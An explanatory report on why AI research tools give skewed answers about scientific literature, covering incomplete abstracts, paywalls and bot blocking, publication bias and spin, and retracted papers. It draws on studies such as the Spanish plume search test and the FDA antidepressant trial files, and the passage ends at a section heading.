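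The abstract field in a database record sometimes holds something other than a usable abstract. Kim and colleagues used a language model to check the abstracts of 10,000 English-language journal articles, drawn at random from those in OpenAlex with an abstract on file and at least one citation. About 12% failed the check. Some fields held website menus or a repository's upload log, and many texts stopped at exactly 200 characters. The most common fault was too little content. For example, one record gave the share of patients whose disease returned but named neither the disease nor the treatment, so a search for either would probably miss it.

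The model's verdicts matched human judges' verdicts on 96% of a 1,000-record subset. The failure rate fell from 20.5% for papers published before 2000 to 6.5% for those from 2020 onward, so the research that bad records make hard to find is mostly older.

With enough effort, a provider can fill many of these gaps. Zhong and colleagues merged records from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, then fetched missing abstracts from publishers' data services and open-access PDFs, and collected others by hand from publishers' web pages. Afterwards, 96.4% of their 263,393 papers up to 2025 had an abstract. The rest were older, closed-access papers whose abstracts were not in any of the sources.

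### What an abstract leaves out

A system that has only a trial's abstract can miss outcomes reported elsewhere in the paper, and may wrongly report that the trial did not measure them. Full text also helps with the search itself. Webster cites an experiment by computer scientist Jimmy Lin on MEDLINE articles, in which searching paragraph-sized passages of the full text consistently worked better than searching abstracts alone. Full text also contains details that change how a reader should interpret a result. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined studies of AI models with a reasoning mode, in which the model works through a problem at length before answering. Only 2.2% of the abstracts disclosed whether the researchers had turned the mode on, compared with 21.2% of the full texts, so even the full text would usually leave the question open. A system summarizing abstracts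 could easily present a result for a model with reasoning turned off as a result about AI in general.

These studies do not test whether full text changes an AI system's answer. Lin measured what a search found, and Gringras and Salahshoor counted what the texts disclosed. A direct test would give one model the same papers twice, first as abstracts and then as full texts, and compare its conclusions. Without such a test, it is unclear how often the missing detail would change them.

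### Paywalls, blocked software and scanned pages

An AI tool cannot always get past a paywall, even when its user has a subscription. Webster writes that many publishers do not allow AI systems to use the full text of their papers, although Semantic Scholar has agreements with some of them.

Websites may also block software, even when the papers are free, partly because automated visitors can overload a site and the site often cannot distinguish a company's crawler from an agent fetching one article for a researcher. Open repositories face the same problem. In January 2026 their international confederation, COAR, published a guide for repository managers called "Dealing with Bots", which Price (2026) lists in *AI Roundup*.

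A publisher may offer an older paper only as scanned images of the printed pages. A person can read the scans, but a search engine cannot match a phrase in them until someone has converted them into text.

### The Spanish plume test

The best evidence on how these barriers combine comes from meteorology. The Spanish plume is a weather pattern that accompanies severe storms in western Europe. For a review published in 2025, David Schultz and two coauthors collected 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023 that contain the exact phrase "Spanish plume". Of these, 84 mention it only in passing and 18 discuss it substantially.

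Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, gave five AI tools the same prompt in late July and early August 2026. The prompt asked for as many articles containing the phrase as possible and named the databases the human reviewers had searched. The team counted an article only if the tool's report named it. They later ran the two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, with a login to the University of Manchester's library.

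| Tool | Model | Found, of 102 | Found after library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | Claude Opus 5 | 7 | Not tested |

Together the five tools found 57 articles in the first comparison. Some of the other 45 may be among the 19 articles that Gemini counted but did not name in its report. Each tool found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the plume substantially.

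Recent articles were easier to find. Together, the tools found 21 of the 27 articles from 2020 onward (78%), 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%), and two of the four older ones. Results also varied by journal.

| Journal | Publisher | Articles | Found by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weather and Forecasting* | American Meteorological Society | 5 | 5 |
| *International Journal of Climatology* | Wiley | 6 | 6 |
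| *Natural Hazards and Earth System Sciences* | Copernicus | 3 | 3 |
| *Monthly Weather Review* | American Meteorological Society | 4 | 3 |
| *Quarterly Journal of the Royal Meteorological Society* | Wiley | 13 | 9 |
| *Meteorological Applications* | Wiley | 3 | 2 |
| *Atmospheric Research* | Elsevier | 7 | 4 |
| *Weather* | Wiley | 35 | 13 |
| *Journal of Geophysical Research: Atmospheres* | Wiley | 3 | 0 |
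| All other journals | Various | 23 | 12 |

Access explains much of this pattern. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, and the tools found 10 of its 11. But its website blocked automated requests from Claude Code, which found none of the 11 without a login, while Codex could access the site and found eight. Wiley offers articles in *Weather* from before about 2005 only as scans, with basic details and a reference list. The tools found two of 11 such articles, compared with seven of 11 articles of the same age in other journals.

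A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science and 183 in Google Scholar, because Web of Science covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, and most of the articles use the phrase only in the body of the text. Neither agent could use Web of Science without a subscription. Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA and cut Claude Code off after 15 results.

### What the library login changed

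Most of the gain from logging in came from Wiley, which publishes 62 of the 102 articles. Logging in raised Codex's count of Wiley articles from 21 to 53, and Claude Code's from 12 to 53. The two agents differed more in the ages of the articles they gained.

| Articles published | Codex before login | Codex after | Claude Code before login | Claude Code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
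| 2020 onward | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

After logging in, Codex found a similar share of articles from every period, while Claude Code still missed most of the oldest ones. The login gave the agents access to subscription content and got them past websites that had blocked them, so the test cannot separate the effect of paywalls from the effect of blocking.

Al Kalbani and colleagues ran each search only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between tools, though it is unlikely to explain a rise from 15 articles to 79. Kudelka (2026), in *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows*, repeated searches with four AI tools and found that the results changed from run to run and overlapped little with a list that a librarian had built from Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar.

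The ranking of the five tools deserves less weight. The team did not control which tools had a login or saved browser data in the first comparison. They also used each company's entry-level paid plan, which limits how much a deep-research tool can search. Companies have since released newer models, though a better model would not by itself give a tool access to paywalled papers.

The task was also unusual. Missing the 84 articles that mention a Spanish plume only in passing would rarely harm an answer about what causes one. A search of abstracts is also bound to miss an exact phrase that appears only in the body of an article. The results for the 18 substantial articles are more relevant to ordinary questions, and the best tool still missed a third of those.

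The team tested only one topic in one field and did not test specialist academic assistants. Those assistants may not find more. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, which Tay maintains, cites studies in which Elicit's results were more often relevant than those of completed review searches, but Elicit missed more of the relevant studies.

### When the tools had every paper

Al Kalbani and colleagues then removed the access problem by giving all 102 PDFs to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM. All three correctly identified the 18 substantial articles, but they also labelled many of the 84 passing mentions as substantial. Codex mislabelled 66, NotebookLM 65 and Claude Code 34.

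Each tool next wrote a synthesis of the literature. Codex left out five of the 18 substantial articles, although it had their full text. NotebookLM wrote that there was "absolute consensus", although the prompt told it not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, but the 1968 article that first defined it described warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several of the supplied articles contain the same mistake. Two experts rated the syntheses as largely accurate but found little insight in them.

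A library login lets a model read more of the literature, but the model may still be wrong about which papers matter.

### The "missing middle"

Mya Poe and Dylan Dryer argue in *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), an essay in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, that paywalls cause a "missing middle" in literature reviews written by AI. As Al Kalbani and colleagues summarize the essay, these reviews cite a few foundational works from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster published since 2023, with little in between.

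The plume results support part of the claim. The tools found far fewer of the articles from 1995 to 2019 than of the newer ones, and logging in evened out Codex's results. But the collection has only four articles from before 1995, too few to show whether old classics are easier to find than the work that followed.

Paywalls may not be the only cause, either. In the synthesis test, where every tool had every article, NotebookLM still cited the oldest and newest articles more often than those in between. Claude Code favoured recent articles, and Codex leaned toward older ones. Each tool produced only one synthesis, so these patterns could be due to chance, but they show that gaps in a tool's citations do not prove it lacked access to the articles.

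Favoring recent papers doesn't always distort an average much. Suppose 20 older cash-transfer trials found an average effect of 0.30 and 20 recent ones found 0.10, for an overall average of 0.20. A system that found 48% of the older trials and 78% of the recent ones, as the five tools together did for plume articles from 1995 on, would calculate an average of about 0.18. The risk is greater for a treatment that researchers stopped testing around 2000, because nearly all the evidence on it is old. Without a login, Claude Code found only 6% of the plume articles from before 2000.

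## Unpublished null results

A library login can open a published paper to an AI system, but it can't produce a paper that nobody published. Journals print positive results more often than null or negative ones, a tendency known as publication bias. (A null result is one that shows no effect of the thing tested.)

In 1979, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the tendency for null results to go unpublished the "file drawer problem." *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case, in which journals print only the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% stay in file drawers. Every published paper on the question would then report the same false effect.

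Usually nobody can tell how close a field is to that worst case, because no list of its unpublished studies exists. Antidepressant research is an exception.

### The antidepressant trials

A company seeking to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. The company specifies the main outcome and method of analysis in advance, then submits the raw data and the results of that analysis. The FDA's files therefore include trials that no journal published. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) used those files to check the published record of 12 antidepressants. They counted a trial as unpublished only after searching databases and reference lists and writing to the manufacturer.

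| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) reported positive results, but the FDA counted 38 of 74 trials (51%) as positive.

The 11 trials in the middle of the table failed on the main outcome named in their protocols, but the articles about them presented a different, positive result as the main finding. Two of these articles reported the failed outcome less prominently, and nine left it out.

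Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes (the difference in average improvement between drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation). The overall effect size was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so the articles overstated the benefit by 32%. For individual drugs, the overstatement ranged from 11% to 69%.

The missing-study formula accounts for a little over half of that gap. By the FDA's figures, the published trials averaged 0.37, and the unpublished ones, which included 27% of the patients, averaged 0.15. Multiplying 0.27 by the difference of 0.22 gives 0.06, the amount by which 0.37 exceeds the average of 0.31 for all trials. The other 0.04 arose because the articles reported larger effects than the FDA had found for the same trials, so recovering every unpublished trial would not have removed that part of the error.

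The drugs still beat placebo when published and unpublished trials were counted together. An AI system that relied on the journals would have correctly concluded that they worked, but it would have overestimated how well and how reliably.

### Selective reporting in abstracts

Many AI systems read only the abstract, where a disappointing result can disappear even if the article reports it accurately. de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, followed 105 antidepressant trials, including the original 74, from the FDA's files to the published abstract. The FDA had judged 52 of them negative or questionable. Of these:

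- 27 never appeared in a journal.
- 10 appeared with a positive result in place of the failed main outcome.
- 5 appeared with an abstract that called the drug effective anyway.
- 5 had an abstract with a milder slant, such as a remark that the drug did better numerically.
- 1 had no abstract, and its discussion section claimed a trend towards benefit.
- 4 stated plainly that the drug had not done better than placebo.

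So four of the 77 published trials, about 5%, were clearly reported as negative. Researchers call the slanted wording "spin". In one article on fluoxetine, the main result was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but the conclusion described an effect "significantly more marked" than that of placebo.

Reporting bias has causes other than drug companies' profits. In a set of 142 papers on psychotherapy for depression, 49 had negative results, but only 12 abstracts included the conclusion that the therapy had worked no better than the comparison. Positive antidepressant trials also received nearly three times as many citations as negative ones (92 against 32), so an assistant that ranks papers by citations would tend to put the positive ones first.

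Language models are easily swayed by spin. In *Caught in the Web of Words*, Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had failed on their main outcomes with versions that researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. They asked 22 models to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. On average, the models rated the spun version 3.38 points higher. In an earlier experiment with the same abstracts, the gap for human experts was 0.71. The models' gap fell to 1.14 when the prompt told them to decide first whether an abstract contained spin. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

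### How more searching could make an answer worse

Sun and Guo (2026), in *When More Evidence Hurts*, argue that publication bias can make a system more likely to be wrong as it reads more papers. They call this "evidence drift". Their proof concerns treatments that in truth do nothing, and it rests on three premises:

1. Each paper the system retrieves is positive with probability 1/2 + b, where b is above zero and doesn't depend on whether the treatment works.
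2. The papers' results are independent of one another.
3. The system takes a majority vote. It reports a benefit if more than half of the papers are positive, and no effect otherwise.

Suppose the system reads t papers. The positive share will be 1/2 + b on average, with a standard deviation of σ/√t, where σ² = (1/2 + b)(1/2 − b). The system gives the wrong answer whenever the share exceeds 1/2. That threshold lies b below the average, which is b√t/σ standard deviations, so for large t:

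probability of wrongly reporting a benefit ≈ Φ(b√t/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean. As t grows, b√t/σ grows too, and the probability of a wrong answer approaches 1.

Take b = 0.1, so that 60% of papers on a useless treatment are positive. Then σ = √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. With 20 papers, b√t/σ is about 0.91 and the probability of error is about 0.82. With 100 papers, the figures are 2.04 and 0.98. (The formula is an approximation. The exact probability for 20 papers is 0.76, because the rule counts a ten-to-ten tie as no effect.)

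As with the selective set of cash-transfer trials, adding more papers reduces the random error but not the bias, so the conclusion is less likely to be right by luck.

Sun and Guo's own system combines the confidence of each supporting paper by a rule called noisy-OR, rather than taking a majority vote. Under this rule, two papers that each give 0.6 confidence in a claim together give 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. They simulated both methods with b = 0.1, and in each the error rate rose from 61% to 81% over 20 reports. It rose more slowly, from 59% to 70%, when successive reports were correlated. It rose faster, to nearly 100%, when the system gave null findings less confidence than positive ones.

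### The test on 140 medical questions

Sun and Guo next tested the idea on 140 questions derived from Cochrane reviews. The reviews had found that the treatment helped in 70 of them and had no effect in the other 70. Their system searches PubMed in steps. After each step, it extracts causal claims from the new abstracts, adds them to a graph, and recalculates the probability of each answer. With early stopping, the search ends when those probabilities barely change between steps, or when a second model, trained on past searches, rates the state of the evidence as getting worse.

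| Method | Right on true nulls | Right on real benefits | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without retrieval | 42.9% | 91.4% | 67.1% |
| Ordinary RAG with 10 abstracts | 31.4% | 95.7% | 63.6% |
| Graph system, one search step | 98.6% | 15.7% | 57.1% |
| Graph system, up to 3 steps | 47.1% | 81.4% | 64.3% |
| Graph system, up to 20 steps | 40.0% | 82.9% | 61.4% |
| Graph system with early stopping | 61.4% | 77.1% | 69.3% |

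Giving the language model ten abstracts made it worse at recognising treatments that don't work. The full-depth search got 28 of the 70 true nulls right, while a version that stopped at the best step for each question, chosen in hindsight, got 46. The system had therefore reached the right answer on 18 nulls and then switched to a wrong one. It did this on only four of the questions where the treatment had a real benefit.

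Answers drifted more often on well-studied topics. For this comparison, Sun and Guo added 32 questions about harmful treatments and split all 172 by whether both the treatment and the outcome matched a term in the US National Library of Medicine's standard vocabulary. Where both matched, answers drifted from right to wrong on 36.4% of the questions, compared with 17.3% of the others. The matching questions had about twice as many abstracts on average (12.1 against 6.3), which fits the theorem.

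Sun and Guo also ran a published medical system, KGARevion, which checks claims against a fixed database of medical relationships. KGARevion called 59 of the 70 useless treatments beneficial. The database can record that a drug treats a condition or is unsafe for it, but not that the drug has no effect, so even a published null result would be lost.

### Weaknesses in the argument

The most questionable premise is that papers are equally likely to report positive results whether or not a treatment works. If that were true, the literature would provide no evidence about whether the treatment works, no matter how one read it.

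Unpublished null results alone would seldom make the literature on a useless drug mostly positive. Suppose researchers run 100 trials of the drug and five look positive by chance. Even if journals publish all five, positive papers are the majority only if journals publish fewer than five of the other 95.

Selective reporting makes a false majority much easier to reach. In the antidepressant files, 11 of the 36 non-positive trials were published as positive and only three as non-positive. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Of 15 non-positive trials, seven were published as non-positive, two appeared only in a pooled article with a positive conclusion, and six were not published. The table applies both sets of rates to 100 trials of a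 useless drug, five of them positive by chance, and to 100 trials of an effective drug, 80 of them positive.

| Reporting as for | Positive share of published trials, useless drug | Positive share, effective drug |
|---|---|---|
| Older antidepressants | 81% | 98% |
| Newer antidepressants | 28% | 90% |

At the older rates, b is about 0.31 for the useless drug, and as papers accumulate, a majority vote would soon be almost certain to give the wrong answer. At the newer rates, the majority is correct, and each further paper makes the vote more reliable. More searching can therefore help or hurt, depending on how the field reports failed trials. The calculation may overstate the risk of a wrong answer at the older rates, because those trials tested drugs that worked somewhat and probably had more positive secondary results to report.

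The positive share also differs between the two drugs in both rows, so the literature carries information about whether a drug works. This agrees with Sun and Guo's results. By the fourteenth step, their system assigned useless treatments an average probability of benefit of 0.43, while the average for effective ones rose to 0.60. A system with data on how positive the literature on a useless treatment tends to look could set its threshold above one half.

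A majority vote is also a weak method because it ignores the size of the trials and of the effects they found. In the antidepressant case, counting the verdicts of the published articles gave a success rate of 94% instead of 51%. A meta-analysis of the same articles overstated the effect by about a third, a smaller but still serious error.

Reading more results is harmful only when the selection of results is bad enough. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave language models up to 16 experimental results from gene and drug screens and a catalogue of genetic studies, all bearing on a biological hypothesis. Some results supported the hypothesis, some counted against it and some were inconclusive. Every model became more confident of the correct answer as the results accumulated, although the models tended to change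 their estimates by more than each result justified.

The samples in Sun and Guo's test are small. On true nulls, the number of correct answers fell from 33 with three steps to 28 with 20, and from 30 with no retrieval to 22 with ordinary RAG. The comparison of well-studied topics rests on 12 of 33 questions against 24 of 139, and those topics may differ in ways other than the amount of evidence. Early stopping beat the full search by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.019 for overall accuracy), but it got only three more questions right overall than the language model with no retrieval (97 against 94).

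The drift rate is also one-sided, because it counts answers that went from right to wrong but not those that went from wrong to right. Between three steps and 20, drift doubled from 11 questions to 22, but the number of wrong answers rose by only four because other answers went from wrong to right and offset most of the extra losses.

Stopping the search early hides the bias without removing it, because the first papers come from the same skewed literature as the rest. Under the theorem's premises, with b = 0.1, a system that reads a single paper is wrong 60% of the time. It does better than a coin toss only if it stops after two or four papers, and only because the rule counts a tie as no effect. Early stopping in the test probably benefited from a similar default, as the one-step result in the table suggests. With little evidence, the graph system nearly always answers "no effect", which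 is right for 69 of the 70 useless treatments and wrong for 59 of the 70 useful ones. Stopping early keeps some of that default. Compared with the full search, it raised accuracy on the useless treatments by 21 percentage points and lowered it on the useful ones by about six. That may be worthwhile where a false recommendation is the worse mistake, but early stopping provides no information about the missing trials.

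### The "null result gap"

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes the "null result gap" as a measure of how much a field's literature overstates its success. The gap is the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or hold up when other researchers repeat the study. In psychology, Chauhan takes the first share to be about 0.92. The second is 0.36, from a project that repeated 100 studies, so the gap is about 0.56. Chauhan's rough estimates of the gap are 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

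Publication bias explains only part of the gap, which also reflects studies that were too small and analyses that researchers adjusted until they found an effect. A failed replication doesn't prove the original claim false. Chauhan describes the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and chose fields with unusually well-documented replication problems.

Chauhan then argues that an AI system that proposes and tests hypotheses would amplify the gap 2.18-fold. That number is the product of three multipliers: 1.4 for retrieval that favours positive papers, 1.3 for summaries that make findings sound stronger, and 1.2 for automated review that favours confident claims. Chauhan chose the multipliers as cautious guesses, guided by studies of related problems rather than measurements of a working system. For example, the 1.4 is loosely based on a finding that strong results in social science were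 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones, which describes journals rather than search engines.

Smaller guesses give smaller answers, such as 1.52 or 1.33. But Chauhan's definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the formula cannot show a system reducing the gap. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 also gives 1.22, but a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1. Chauhan acknowledges this and calls the result an index. Sun and Guo's test offers one rough measurement of the retrieval step. Adding ten abstracts raised the number of useless treatments that the model got wrong from 40 to 48, a factor of 1.2.

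AI systems may also neglect null results when they decide what to look for. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 language models the research puzzles from recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. The human researchers had predicted no effect in only 0.8% of the papers, and every model predicted it much less often than that. In 90.6% of the cases where the researchers had predicted no effect, none of the models did. Deep-research tools with web search also rarely predicted it. Bao and colleagues suggest publication bias in the training text as one possible cause. An agent that seldom considers that a treatment might do nothing may also seldom search for trials that found no effect, though the study did not test searching.

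### Trial registries

Registries are the proposed remedy with the best evidence. Researchers record a trial in a public database before they know the result, so there is a record even if no article is published. A system that searches a registry can learn that twelve trials took place when only seven have results. It can also compare the planned main outcome with the published one, which would have exposed the switched outcomes in the antidepressant articles. People seldom make that comparison. *RegCheck* (2026), which presents a tool to automate it, cites a survey in which 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial registry in the previous two years.

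Reporting improved after medical journals began requiring registration in 2005 and US law began requiring it for most drug trials in 2007. In the 2022 study by Turner and colleagues, the share of non-positive trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% for the older drugs (after a slight recount of those trials) to 47% for the newer ones. The overstatement of the effect fell from 0.10 to 0.05. De Vries and colleagues found that all 25 trials in their set completed in 2004 or later had been published, including nine negative ones. Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants may also have contributed to the improvement.

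Registries also have large gaps. In *ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025), Park, Liu and colleagues describe an AI search tool that combines ClinicalTrials.gov with PubMed. They counted 543,172 registered studies, of which 60,449 were complete and had posted results. Many of the others were still running, but weak enforcement has also left results missing or out of date. The 2007 law does not cover trials of behavioural treatments such as psychotherapy, and it would not cover a cash-transfer programme. Pooling registries and papers does not solve the problem. *Developing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Using One Million Clinical Trials* (2025) describes a database that pools both, and lists publication bias and an excess of American trials among its limitations.

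### Statistical correction

Statisticians try to infer the missing studies from the pattern of the published ones. They often use a funnel plot, which graphs each trial's effect against its precision. If small trials with poor results are missing, the plot is lopsided, and a method called trim-and-fill adds hypothetical trials to balance it.

Trim-and-fill fails when publication depends on a trial's result but not its size. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* shows funnel plots of the published trials, and none looks lopsided even though 23 of the 74 trials are missing. This is probably because the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with medians of 146 and 153 patients. In Sun and Guo's test, trim-and-fill correctly identified 54.3% of the true nulls and 61.4% of the real benefits, and it worked for only three-quarters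 of the questions.

In *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence*, Dan, Nakano and Hoshino (2026) tested several corrections on a larger antidepressant collection that included recovered unpublished trials. The effect was 0.248 in the full collection and 0.31 in the published part alone. One standard correction cut the estimate to 0.03 and another raised it to 0.35.

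Dan and colleagues' own method uses outside information about how patients fare without treatment. Trials with sicker patients tend to report larger effects, so if the untreated patients in published trials are sicker than patients in general, journals have probably favoured trials with larger effects. The method gave 0.22, with a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.30 that includes the true figure. However, a simpler calculation on the full collection gives 0.285, which is closer to the uncorrected 0.31 than to 0.22, so the method's success is less clear. The method also has to take the fraction of trials that went unpublished from registries, because it cannot work this out from published trials alone. An AI system using the method would also need usable numbers from every trial, which abstracts often lack.

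### Publishing failures

Registries and corrections work around the missing papers, but another remedy is to publish them. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the question and methods and accepts the article before the results exist. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers and 44% of 71 Registered Reports reported positive results. Some of that difference may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for ideas they already doubt.

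Lee argues that the old reason for leaving failures unpublished was the effort of finding and reading them, and that language models have removed most of that effort. Chauhan likewise proposes databases of null results for AI systems to search and train on. For a question about a useless treatment, such a database could supply the studies missing from a majority vote.

It would need editing, however. A large, well-run trial that finds no effect is strong evidence, but a failed experiment with too few participants is weak evidence, and Lee warns that publishing many poor reports could be worse than the current lack of them. Lee proposes a test in which language models predict the outcomes of 200 to 500 completed trials, with and without access to records of related failures, but reports no results from it.

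## Retracted, fabricated and double-counted papers

A corpus can also skew an answer by including papers that should not count. Journals retract some papers because the data or analysis was unsound, and some papers describe research that never took place. Others repeat a trial that an earlier paper already reported, so the same evidence appears twice. AI tools often treat these as ordinary studies.

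### How a retracted paper stays in use

Retracting a paper seldom removes it from circulation. The journal publishes a notice, often as a separate article with its own DOI (a permanent identifier), and usually marks the original on its website. An index that collected the paper earlier keeps the old text until the provider updates the record. If the update only changes a status field, the paper's embedding stays the same, and so does its similarity to a question.

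Suppose a journal retracts a trial titled "Do cash transfers keep girls in school?" A user who asks that question has typed the title, so both keyword and embedding search will rank the trial near the top. Copies on preprint servers and authors' home pages may have no retraction notice, and a PDF downloaded before the retraction won't have one either.

A language model may also have learned a retracted paper's findings in training. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used to train models, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022. The collection held about 12,200 of them, or one in three. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Gracia did not test whether models trained on peS2o repeat those papers' findings.

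### Tay's two tests

Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* compares how AI tools handled two retracted papers in June 2025. One was a *Nature Communications* article on mentorship that many critics had discussed. Almost nobody had written about the other since its journal retracted it in 2021, after a reader spotted errors in the analysis. Tay turned the mentorship paper's title into a question.

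| Tool | Well-publicised paper | Little-known paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | Mentioned the retraction | Mentioned the retraction |
| Gemini Deep Research | Mentioned the retraction | Mentioned the retraction |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Mentioned the retraction | No result given |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | Mentioned the retraction and the criticisms | Used the paper without warning |
| Elicit | Mentioned the retraction | Did not find the paper |
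| Undermind | Used the paper without warning | Mentioned the retraction |
| Primo Research Assistant | Used the paper without warning | Used the paper without warning |
| scite assistant | Used the paper without warning | Found it only when Tay supplied it in a custom collection |
| SciSpace | Used the paper without warning | Found it only after Tay filtered by year and journal |
| Scopus AI | Left the paper out | No result given |

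Whether a tool mentioned a retraction depended largely on where it could find out about it. The deep-research tools search the open web, where a post on Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions, was enough to alert them. Ai2 ScholarQA, from the Allen Institute for AI, seems to have relied on later articles' comments about the mentorship paper, and no later article had mentioned the other retraction. Undermind mentioned a retraction when the title in the paper's record included "RETRACTED", which was true only of the little-known paper.

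Tay speculates that SciSpace, scite and Elicit rank retracted papers lower, and that the mentorship paper's 40 or more citations offset the penalty. The test included only one paper of each sort, so it cannot give a failure rate. It does show that having the right data is not enough, because scite's index listed the mentorship paper as retracted but its assistant summarized the paper without mentioning the retraction.

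The tools did worse with uploaded files. Tay gave the retracted paper's PDF to NotebookLM, ChatGPT, Gemini, scite, Elicit and SciSpace, and none of them displayed an unprompted warning. They missed the retraction even in a version with "RETRACTED" stamped in bold across the page.

### How often AI tools use retracted papers

Three larger tests from 2025 give rates, although each asked a different kind of question.

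MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a test of four research tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) gave nine free tools the keywords of 15 retracted papers and asked for an overview of the topic and a list of relevant articles. The 15 were the ten most cited retracted papers and five recent retractions.

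| Test | Tool | Retracted papers used without warning |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review, 21 papers | Consensus | 18 (86%) |
| MIT Technology Review, 21 papers | Ai2 ScholarQA | 17 (81%) |
| MIT Technology Review, 21 papers | Perplexity | 11 (52%) |
| MIT Technology Review, 21 papers | Elicit | 5 (24%) |
| Yao and colleagues, 93 papers | Grok 3 | 37 (40%) |
| Yao and colleagues, 93 papers | ChatGPT-4o | 28 (30%) |
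| Yao and colleagues, 93 papers | DeepSeek | 1 (1%) |
| Labenbacher and colleagues, 15 papers | SciSpace | 8 (53%) |
| Labenbacher and colleagues, 15 papers | Claude, Consensus, Perplexity, ScienceOS | 6 each (40%) |
| Labenbacher and colleagues, 15 papers | ChatGPT 4, ChatGPT 5, Gemini | 3 each (20%) |
| Labenbacher and colleagues, 15 papers | Microsoft Copilot | 2 (13%) |

DeepSeek's low figure doesn't reflect good performance, because it made up the references in its answers to 82 of the 93 questions. ChatGPT-4o used 74 of the retracted papers but warned about 46 of them. The questions in that test practically asked for the retracted paper by name, so a model should have found it and warned that it was retracted.

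Keyword overviews are closer to ordinary use. Across all nine tools, they included a retracted paper without warning in 43 of 135 cases (32%). The three research tools did so more often than the six general ones (44% against 26%). Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that research tools rely on databases their owners seldom update. When an overview leaves out a retracted paper, the tool may not have screened it out, since a search can miss any paper.

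Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the rates may be out of date, but the problem persists. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, McIntosh and Agrawal (2026) asked ChatGPT in October 2026 for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT recommended a study by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant, without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017.

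Models do badly at recognizing retracted papers from memory. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 well-known papers that were retracted or in doubt, and asked it to rate each one's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. When the team turned retracted papers' findings into 61 statements and asked ten times whether each was true, about two-thirds of the answers agreed with the statement.

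Asking a model directly whether a paper has been retracted helps only a little. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three models without web access about 161 famous papers that had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models labelled 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. In many cases, the only reason given was that the abstract did not mention a retraction.

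Some chatbots seem to use the author's name to guess whether a paper has been retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test of 21 chatbots on a reference list that included 100 papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the 50 retracted papers. They also wrongly labelled almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other people named J. Boldt.

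### Invented and mass-produced papers

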